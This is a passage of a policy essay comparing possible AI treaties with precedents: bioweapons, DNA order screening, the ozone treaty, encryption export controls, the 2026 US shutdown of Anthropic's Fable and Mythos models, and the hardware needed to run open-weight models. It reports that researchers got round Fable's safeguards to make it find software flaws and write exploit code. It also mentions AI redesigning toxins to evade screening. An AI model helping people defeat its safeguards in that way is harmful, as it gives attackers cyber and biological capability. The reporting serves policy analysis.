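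The Soviet Union committed the gravest known violation of the treaty, which it had helped to found. It was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official copies, and it enlarged its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect. They began to grasp the programme's size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

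The Soviet case mainly counts against relying on a promise that no one can check. It does not prove that a thing that copies itself cannot be controlled, because the programme was also large. It had production plants, test sites and more employees than many armies, and it survived because no one outside had the right to inspect it. Inspectors might have failed anyway, as they did in Iraq's nuclear buildings, but regular visits would have made so much activity harder and more expensive to hide. An AI treaty without inspections would have the same weakness, even if it covered only the largest and most visible data centres.

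### Screening DNA orders

Since governments can't withdraw the published genomes, biosecurity specialists have concentrated on the purchase of DNA. Most people who want a long piece of DNA order it from a company. Before making it, a careful company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches one of them and the customer has no good reason for ordering it, the company refuses.

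Screening was voluntary at first. Several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common rules. The American government issued guidance the next year, and in 2024 it announced that researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revision of the federal rules in May 2025.

The screening system has gaps. Some companies don't belong to the consortium, rivals can save money by not screening, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers to fix the software, which then caught most but not all of the redesigned sequences.

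Screening DNA orders is useful even if it misses some dangerous ones, because it checks what customers buy, wherever they got the idea. Someone who takes advice from a downloaded model with its safeguards removed still has to order the DNA. Pan and Cheng are right that no company can monitor what people ask such a model, but a DNA supplier can still check their orders. Screening doesn't prevent harms that require no order from a supplier, such as using a model to break into computers.

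### What an AI treaty could borrow

A general purpose criterion for AI would forbid anyone to train, modify or run a model in order to build weapons of mass destruction or commit other listed crimes. Governments and companies would have reason to obey it, because they have staff who may report violations, property that courts can seize and reputations to lose. An individual with a laptop could evade it, as Aum evaded the police. That alone wouldn't make the rule useless, since every state bans murder even though it is also easy to commit in private.

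A more awkward difficulty is that the developers of open-weight models don't intend harm. A firm that releases a general model for coding and conversation has a legitimate purpose, even if somebody later uses the model to plan an attack, so the chemical treaty's criterion would allow the release. To restrict such releases, an AI treaty would need something closer to the chemical schedules: a list of dangerous abilities, with tests for them and stricter duties for models found to have them. Negotiators would have to update that list much faster than those schedules, which received their first additions only after more than twenty years.

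The division of labour between inspectors and police also carries over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and deliberately leaves smaller activities alone. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached from outside, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three, which depend on people, could start soonest. Biopreparat is a warning about depending on them, since a staff of that size kept the secret for some fifteen years before Pasechnik left. The paper acknowledges that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are.

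Below that scale, a treaty would have to work through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Pan and Cheng point to a precedent, Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to adopt and enforce laws against private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They want governments to affirm that this duty includes reducing the risk that AI will help such groups.

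Critics reasonably reply that the chemical treaty could ignore small groups because they could do only limited damage. One person with a capable enough model, they argue, might do harm on the scale of a state. A treaty that binds states and companies but not individuals would then miss the main danger, and catching most offenders would be little comfort if a single one could kill millions.

The reply assumes that a lack of expertise holds such people back, and that a model can supply it. Aum's history partly supports this. The sect had chemists and money but couldn't get its factory to work, and its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin harmed no one as far as investigators could tell. Some of these failures came from mistakes that a good adviser might have caught, but others came from the difficulty of building and running equipment in secret, which advice alone doesn't remove.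 The reply also assumes that no later barrier, such as a DNA supplier's refusal, would stop the attacker, and that vaccines, disease surveillance and other defences won't improve as quickly as the attacker's tools.

These assumptions are easiest to accept for contagious disease, where a small stock can cause a large disaster, and hardest to accept for chemical weapons, where an attacker needs tonnes of material however good the advice. If a freely available model could enable an untrained person to start an epidemic, punishing misuse afterwards would come too late, and a treaty would have to prevent the release of such a model.

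## Ozone: a treaty on new production that left existing stock in use

A treaty that stopped further releases of open-weight models would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1980s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then inside most of the world's refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foams. CFCs are safe to handle, but they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. Their chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported heavy ozone losses over Antarctica every spring, and two years later governments agreed on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Every country has since ratified it.

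### What the treaty counts

Most ozone-depleting gas escaped while people used, tested or threw away the products containing it, and only a small part escaped from factories. But *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy, explains that users were too scattered for anyone to monitor. Negotiators therefore chose to limit what each country produced and consumed. Supporters of an AI treaty reason similarly when they propose to bind developers but not individual laptop users.

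"Consumption" has a special meaning in the protocol:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty's consumption figure measures the new gas supplied to a country in a year, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting people's refrigerators. Gas that companies destroy by an approved method, or use up in making other chemicals, doesn't count as production. Recycled gas doesn't count either, so a repairer can refill a refrigerator with gas drained from an old one without using any of the national allowance.

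Each gas is also weighted by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. CFC-113, a cleaning fluid for electronics, has a weight of 0.8. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 20 of them and imports 50 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore has a consumption of 100 − 20 + (50 × 0.8), or 120 weighted tonnes. A country may swap one CFC for another as long as its total stays under the limit. Halons, which fill fire extinguishers and have weights of up to 10, have a separate limit.

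The first limits were mild. Countries had to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level in 1993 and to half in 1998. In 1990 members agreed to stop production by 2000, and they later brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Halons had to be phased out by 1994. Developing countries that used little of the gases got ten extra years, and legal production of CFCs for ordinary uses ended everywhere in 2010.

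Members could tighten the limits this quickly because the Montreal Protocol lets them do so by vote. A two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive notice. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 members adopted one to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

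An AI treaty would probably need a procedure at least this fast. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments first addressed ozone loss with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to research but not to cuts. They had time for this because ozone was disappearing slowly. AI improves much faster, so Finke would set limits first and have a new organisation work out later when it is safe to relax them.

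### Why countries and companies went along

From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. The protocol also provided for bans on importing refrigerators and other products that contained the gases. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, unless it could show that it was keeping to the limits.

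China and India still held back at first. McDonald reported in 1989 that they seemed to be waiting for an offer of help. It came the following year as the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) describes how the fund bought out CFC factories. The fund set aside $150 million for China's factories and $82 million for India's, based largely on what the owners would lose by closing early. China spent $17 million of its share on a factory for a substitute.

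CFCs fit the critics' picture of a controllable technology poorly. They were cheap and so easy to make that 22 countries, nine of them developing, produced them in 1986. Yet the larger plants in developed countries made about 95 per cent of the world's output. Companies in the European Economic Community made half of the reported production of the two most common CFCs that year, and companies in the United States made nearly a third. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. Big plants could undercut small ones, so production was concentrated enough for the treaty to control, even though nothing needed to make CFCs was scarce.

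The chokepoint didn't last, because production moved to developing countries during their ten extra years. By 2015 they were making about half of the world's HFC-134a, the main replacement for the CFC used in refrigerators, but by then their governments had already joined the treaty. An AI treaty might similarly need countries to join before they become important producers of strong models.

DuPont spent more than a decade resisting regulation. By the late 1970s its chemists had found several possible replacements, but it shelved them because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were still on sale. CFCs earned little because the industry had too many factories. A worldwide limit would create a market for new chemicals that DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price, and that few rivals could make. The company backed an international limit in 1986. In March 1988, days after a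 scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it called for a complete end to CFCs. DuPont insisted that only the science had changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit, public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules.

Once the limits were certain, replacements arrived sooner than expected. Experts had said in 1988 that new compounds would need at least five years to reach the market, but DuPont and its British rival ICI opened the first commercial HFC-134a plants in 1990. According to Seidel and colleagues, its price settled at about double that of CFCs. Some customers stopped needing a substitute. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how electronics companies first called CFC-113 essential, then found other ways to clean circuit boards or avoid cleaning them. World consumption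 of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Falkner argues that these company decisions did as much as diplomacy to make tighter limits possible.

### The gas that stayed in the refrigerators

The protocol's limits never applied to gas already inside a product. The original definitions, which the UN Environment Programme publishes as *Article 1*, exclude any controlled substance in a manufactured product, as do the current ones. Someone who bought a refrigerator in 1985 could legally run it until it broke. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, industry's main worry was that a sudden change would make existing equipment useless. A treaty that recalled every refrigerator would have needed inspectors in hundreds of millions of homes, and would probably have lost the companies' support.

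Scientists call the gas still sitting in equipment a "bank". Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer*, track it with a simple rule:

this year's bank = last year's bank × (1 − fraction that leaks) + new gas sealed into equipment

When production stops, the bank can only shrink. But the leaks are legal, and they slow the ozone layer's recovery. Lickley and colleagues calculated that chlorine over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in 2080 if the banks were left to leak, in 2074 if governments had destroyed them all in 2020, and in 2067 if they had done so in 2000. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) calls the leaking banks a "major gap" in the treaty.

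Leaving the old equipment in use therefore delayed recovery by about thirteen years, if we assume, unrealistically, that all of it could have been emptied in 2000. The treaty was plainly still worth having. The World Meteorological Organization, in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have been falling since about 2000. It expects the ozone layer to recover by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

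### Gas leaks away, but files don't

If old foam holds 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and leaks 4 per cent of what remains each year, a rate within the range that Solomon and colleagues give, about 665 tonnes are left after 10 years, 500 after 17 and 130 after 50. The leaked gas keeps destroying ozone for decades, but the total leaked can never exceed 1,000 tonnes. Collecting and destroying half of the gas still in the foam prevents half of the damage that gas would cause.

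A thousand downloaded copies of an AI model could become ten or ten million in 50 years, and each would work as well as the first. Deleting 990 of the original thousand would achieve almost nothing, because the owner of any other copy could replace them all in an afternoon. Enforcement is also harder. Scientists discovered illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s by measuring the air, as Solomon and colleagues recount, but copying a file leaves no such trace.

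Governments could safely ignore old refrigerators mainly because the gas in them would run out. Released models don't run out, but better models can overtake them. Suppose a released model scores 60 on some scale of ability, and the best model available to defenders scores 70 and gains 10 points a year. After five years, the defenders' lead has grown from 10 points to 60.

That lead is valuable when attacker and defender compete directly. If both are searching the same software for flaws, the defender's stronger model should find them first, and the defender can repair them before the weaker model gets there, though many owners of the software are slow to install repairs. The lead is much less valuable when a task has a fixed threshold. If a model needs a score of 50 to guide a beginner through making a particular poison, an old model that passes today will still pass in five years, however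 good the newest one is. Fraud involves both kinds of task. Spam filters can get better at catching fake messages, but fooling the person who reads one is closer to a fixed threshold, because people don't get harder to fool every year.

Defenders can sometimes raise a threshold, for example by screening DNA orders or stockpiling vaccines. The old model's score can also rise somewhat if people fine-tune it or give it better tools.

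The timing of a treaty therefore matters differently for the two kinds of danger. Where defenders compete with attackers, a late treaty would still help. Without one, new open models keep arriving some months behind the best closed ones, and attackers' tools improve along with everyone else's. If releases stopped, the old models would matter less each year, rather like the gas in the foam. Where the danger has a fixed threshold, most of the benefit comes from acting before anyone releases a model that crosses it. A treaty that limited training as well as release would also slow the defenders' models, so old models would take longer to become obsolete.

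### What could stand in for the substitutes

DuPont had something else to sell when it gave up CFCs. The obvious equivalent for an AI developer is to keep its weights private and charge for access. Companies that already do this would gain from a ban on free rivals, and some might support one partly for that reason. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between environmentalists and DuPont a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and recommend looking for more such coalitions.

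DuPont was both the biggest seller of CFCs and one of the companies best placed to sell their substitutes. OpenAI is in a somewhat similar position, since it sells access to closed models and also publishes gpt-oss-120b. But a company known mainly for its open models would, if it had to stop publishing them, have to sell its service against stronger closed models without the feature that attracted its users. It looks more like the small CFC makers in developing countries, which Maxwell and Briscoe count as the main losers from the protocol.

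Users of open models would also need a substitute. CFCs made up a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator, so hardly anyone noticed when the replacement cost more, but people who chose an open model because it was free would notice having to pay. Others want benefits of open weights that Tse and colleagues list, such as control over their own data and independent safety research. A paid service could meet some of these needs if it ran on computers in the customer's country and gave researchers unusually deep access.

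Governments might still distrust a foreign AI service as a substitute for open weights, and India's experience with HFCs suggests why. Seidel and colleagues report that when Indian companies tried to license a foreign process for making HFCs, they could pay an extremely high fee, become the junior partner in a joint venture, or accept limits on exports. The companies found none of these acceptable. A state that depended on a foreign AI service could face similar terms, whereas nobody can withdraw weights it already holds. An AI version of the Multilateral Fund could pay for computing and guarantee access. But the influence or independence that a state expects from releasing models would be much harder to value than the lost profits of a CFC factory, which the original fund's staff could estimate.

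A treaty could also let developers keep publishing models that tests show are below some level of danger. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, are a rough equivalent. Companies sold them as a stopgap, which made the end of CFCs easier to accept. Members later had to phase out HCFCs too, over the objections of companies that had invested in them. If a treaty allowed weaker open models, companies would build products on them and have the same reason to object whenever members wanted to lower the limit.

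## Encryption and model weights: export controls on things that copy

The best precedent for critics of an AI treaty is the US attempt to control exports of encryption software. Anyone can copy software, unlike the refrigerant gases that the ozone treaty covers. Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. It kept strict export rules for another three years, while the software spread around the world, and then dropped most of them.

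### A munition on a floppy disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a secret number, can read it. American intelligence agencies learned a great deal from foreigners who encrypted their messages badly or not at all, and the government used export rules to keep things that way. The rules turned largely on the length of the key, because each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try:

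number of possible keys = 2^(length of the key in bits)

From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export ordinary software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers. Americans could legally buy programs with 128-bit keys in the United States. Those keys have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to search.

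In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export limit. Friends posted it on American computer networks, and people overseas soon had copies. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, though a conviction would not have recalled the copies already abroad. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone.

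The mathematics behind PGP was public too. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised its central method, RSA, in 1977. Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* tells how Mark Miller, who feared that the government would classify their paper, copied it at several shops and mailed it anonymously to hobbyists and magazines across the country. A scientific journal published the paper the following year. After that, a good programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program without obtaining any American file.

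The rules covered code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export his paper, his program or even his instructions in English. Putting the program on the internet counted as exporting it unless he could keep foreigners from downloading it. He sued in 1995, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

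The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment to the American constitution therefore protected it, even though it could also run a computer. A rule that requires a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts accept only with strict safeguards, and the encryption rules lacked these. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could pass an application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

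Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before that hearing, and in 2003 a district judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. People who cite the case as settled law on publishing software overstate it. Another federal appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it ruled in April 2000, after the government had relaxed its rules.

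### Wassenaar's exemption for public software

Many of America's allies had agreed to a looser standard. In 1996 the United States and 32 other countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and control their export through national laws. Its General Software Note exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. Copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. A member could therefore let its citizens post free encryption programs online without breaching the arrangement. American law similarly exempted published software, but the Ninth Circuit noted that this exemption did not apply to encryption.

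In December 1998, under American pressure, Wassenaar's members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. They kept the public-domain exemption, and two years later they dropped the 64-bit limit.

If Wassenaar members added AI weights to the lists, the exemption would probably still cover any model whose licence lets people pass it on freely. Limiting releases would require changing that exemption or negotiating a separate treaty. Wassenaar is an unpromising place to do either, since it works by consensus and includes Russia but not China.

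### What ended the controls

People who went looking for strong encryption could get copies despite the American export rules. But the rules lasted almost nine years after PGP's release and had a large effect on everyone else. The browser company Netscape offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to most foreigners, who generally used what they were given. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted keys weakened to comply with the rules, which attackers could exploit. The government could control what a large company shipped to millions of customers, but it couldn't stop determined people from downloading strong encryption, and foreign governments and criminals were among the most determined.

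American companies hated the arrangement because they had to maintain two versions of their products while foreign rivals could sell stronger encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption. Hagemann (2015), in *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again*, dates the first relaxation of the controls to 1996. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* attributes the change to the benefits policymakers saw for the economy, internet security and civil liberties.

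Copying, free-speech law and commercial demand all contributed to the rule change, but demand was probably decisive. Officials had put up with PGP's spread since 1991, and no appeals court had issued a lasting ruling against them by then. Without widespread copying, though, they could have told the companies that the controls achieved something worth the lost sales. The 1999 decision, even after the court withdrew it, also gave them reason to think judges might soon throw out the rules anyway.

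### How far the parallel holds

Bernstein's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill nearly 700 million pages, too many to print in books and scan. But its size offers little protection against copying, because an ordinary 100-megabit connection can download the file in about 22 hours.

A more important difference is that no one can recreate a model from published mathematics alone. A programmer who understood the RSA paper needed only a home computer to write a working version, but someone who knows how to train a model still has to pay for the training. PGP also ran at full strength on a home computer, whereas the largest models need servers.

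Once people abroad had a well-designed encryption program with 128-bit keys, governments also had nothing left worth withholding, because a stronger program would have added almost nothing to users' privacy. AI models keep improving, so controlling the next one can still be worthwhile after a bad release.

The American export rules tried to keep encryption software from leaving a country where it was legal and common, and any of millions of Americans could send a copy abroad. A treaty that limited the release of certain models in every member country would leave far fewer people with a copy to leak, mainly the developer's staff and anyone who broke into its computers.

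Critics have a stronger argument when they point to commercial demand. Businesses and governments want strong models that they can run themselves, just as they wanted strong encryption, and a country that restricts its own developers gives foreign ones a chance to win those customers. The encryption rules failed partly because other countries didn't share them. That is a reason for the main producers to reach an agreement, but it also suggests that the agreement would be hard to keep.

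### A control on weights that spared published ones

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the American export control list for the first time, as part of a rule that dealt mainly with AI chips. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of these models abroad, with exceptions for close allies.

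Published weights were exempt from the controls because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes a second exemption, for closed models weaker than the best open one, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The reasoning was that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if a better one was available for free.

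The second exemption made the control depend on what foreign developers did. If a Chinese company published a model better than all but two of the closed American ones, the rule would cover only those two. Under the first exemption, a developer could have posted its weights online without a licence, though it would have needed one to send the same weights to a single customer in India. A company was unlikely to give away its best product just to avoid applying for a licence, but the rule would not have stopped one from publishing a dangerous model.

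On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later. More than a year after the announcement, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described 4E091 as unenforced.

### Switching off Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the same administration went further than 4E091 by controlling access to a model whose weights stayed with the developer. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government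 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. People disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company gave the exploit task to eight other models and all of them produced the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from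 Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

The government eased the controls in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

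A single letter cut off users' access to a model around the world within hours. Encryption officials in the 1990s could never do that with PGP, and no government could do it with a model whose weights had been published. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order withheld very little, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. Export controls on a closed model are useful only for abilities that open models don't yet have, which is the principle behind 4E091's second exemption.

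The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. A customer with staff in Canada sued. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory plausible but thinks the law fits weights better than access, and Anthropic wasn't sending its weights anywhere. A developer who publishes weights does send them abroad, but can rely on the exemption for published material that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes. American export law therefore applies most clearly to weights that a company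 transfers privately, and much more weakly to remote access and published weights, which are how most people get to use a model.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such controls are self-defeating because they drive customers to open models. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and share it, and advertised that no border could cut off access. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but the release must have been well under way already, because a company can't train a large model overnight.

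They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price, since the order lasted less than three weeks. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch models easily. Still, the order gave foreign governments a concrete reason to want models that the US government can't turn off.

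### Licences before publication

The encryption rules support Khawam's view that export controls fail after publication but can work before it. They didn't stop PGP from spreading after it was published in June 1991, yet they shaped Netscape's products for years because Netscape needed permission before shipping. For AI, a government could act while a developer still holds the weights, by controlling who else receives them and whether the developer may publish them. Controls on chips apply even earlier. The 2025 rule covered private transfers but not publication, which is the step that matters most for open weights.

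A government that required a licence to publish weights would soon face Bernstein's argument in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* contends that weights generally express nothing, and that courts have upheld restrictions even on source code when the concern was what the code does. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the government warning that courts may apply the source-code cases to weights, as another Lawfare article discusses. The 1999 opinion partly supports each side. The judges protected source code because people write it to be read, and nobody can read a trillion numbers. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable version of a program, on which the judges expressly took no view. But they rejected the idea that a text loses protection because it makes a computer do something.

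Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules suggest what these protections would involve. The law would define in advance which models need a licence, for instance those that tests show can help make a biological weapon. Officials would have a short, fixed time to decide, and a developer could quickly challenge a refusal in court.

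The US government was moving towards licensing in 2026 with little of this in place. The June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern behind it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October the administration had a de facto licensing system for AI models but had not published its framework, so even which models it covered was unclear. Developers can't easily challenge the system's standards until they can see them.

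An international agreement would not solve the problem, because a treaty can't override the American constitution. If the United States promised other countries to stop dangerous releases, it would have to do so through a licensing law that its own courts accepted. Short deadlines for licensing decisions would be the hardest protection to accommodate, since testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and officials may make mistakes under pressure. Although a court can correct a wrongful refusal a few months later, nobody can undo a wrongful approval once people have downloaded the weights.

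## The open-weight releases of 2026: what copying and ordinary hardware allow

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls the model the company's flagship. Copying such a model costs almost nothing. Small models run on ordinary computers, but the strongest ones don't run on them at a useful speed. Critics of an AI treaty are therefore only partly right when they argue that copies of a model like this cost nothing and run on ordinary computers.

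### How big the files are

The size of a model's files depends on how many weights it has and how many bits store each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have traditionally stored each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the files to a quarter of their size, usually with little loss of quality.

A model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about 67 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Running it is harder, because to answer quickly a computer needs all the weights in the fast memory of its graphics cards. A strong home card has only 24 to 32 GB, so the weights alone would fill sixteen of the larger cards.

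The leading open-weight models of 2026 are mostly bigger than this. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a rounded version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights and takes up 368 GB, down from 755 GB. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The news site 4o4 AI gives the model's download size as 865 GB, while vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, puts it at about 960 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights for that model, which Moonshot trained to work at 4 bits. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same number, according to 问舟 (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT Home.

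| Model | Weights | Size of files | Download at 1 gigabit per second | 32 GB cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, rounded to 4 bits | 753 billion | 368 GB | 49 minutes | 12 |
| Worked example, 4 bits | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 hour 7 minutes | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 1 hour 55 minutes | 28 |
| Kimi K3, as released | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 3 hours 28 minutes | 49 |
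| Kimi K3, smallest version | 2.8 trillion | 594 GB | 1 hour 19 minutes | 19 |

Even the largest of these downloads takes only an afternoon.

### What it takes to run them

All three models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups at a time. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, a word or piece of a word. The design saves a lot of calculation but very little memory, because the next token may need different groups.

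These models run on servers. The 4-bit GLM-5.2 needs one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and V4-Pro also runs on eight large chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

Prices are less certain. The AI Bench, a website that advises people on running models, estimated in April 2026 that eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips cost about $200,000, and treated that as the minimum budget for V4-Pro. That is probably too low, because eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which is less than the size of the model's files. The H200s that run GLM-5.2 are a newer version of the same chip, so $200,000 is a reasonable minimum for that model too. At the same price of $25,000 a chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost $1.6 million.

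People can lower these costs by accepting worse answers. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models at home, describes a version of K3 compressed to 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per weight. This version picks the same next token as the full model about 79 per cent of the time, and an 861 GB version does so about 90 per cent of the time. A different token isn't always a worse one, but differences can build up over a long task. Even the smallest version needs 610 GB of memory, for which Unsloth suggests an Nvidia workstation or an Apple desktop linked to a second machine. Fitting K3 on a single 32 GB card would require compressing it to less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

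A computer can also leave most of the weights on its disk and fetch them as needed, so in a sense K3 can run on almost any computer. At 4 bits, the weights used for one token take 52 GB. A home drive that reads 5 GB a second would need about ten seconds to fetch them. K3 always writes out its reasoning before answering, so a 2,000-token reply could take more than five hours. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough for serious work.

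Hobbyists have more success with slightly older models. They roughly estimate that a machine with 384 GB of ordinary memory costs about $4,000 and could run a heavily rounded version of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's trillion-weight model of April 2026, at around ten tokens a second. Few households own such a machine, but a determined person could buy one.

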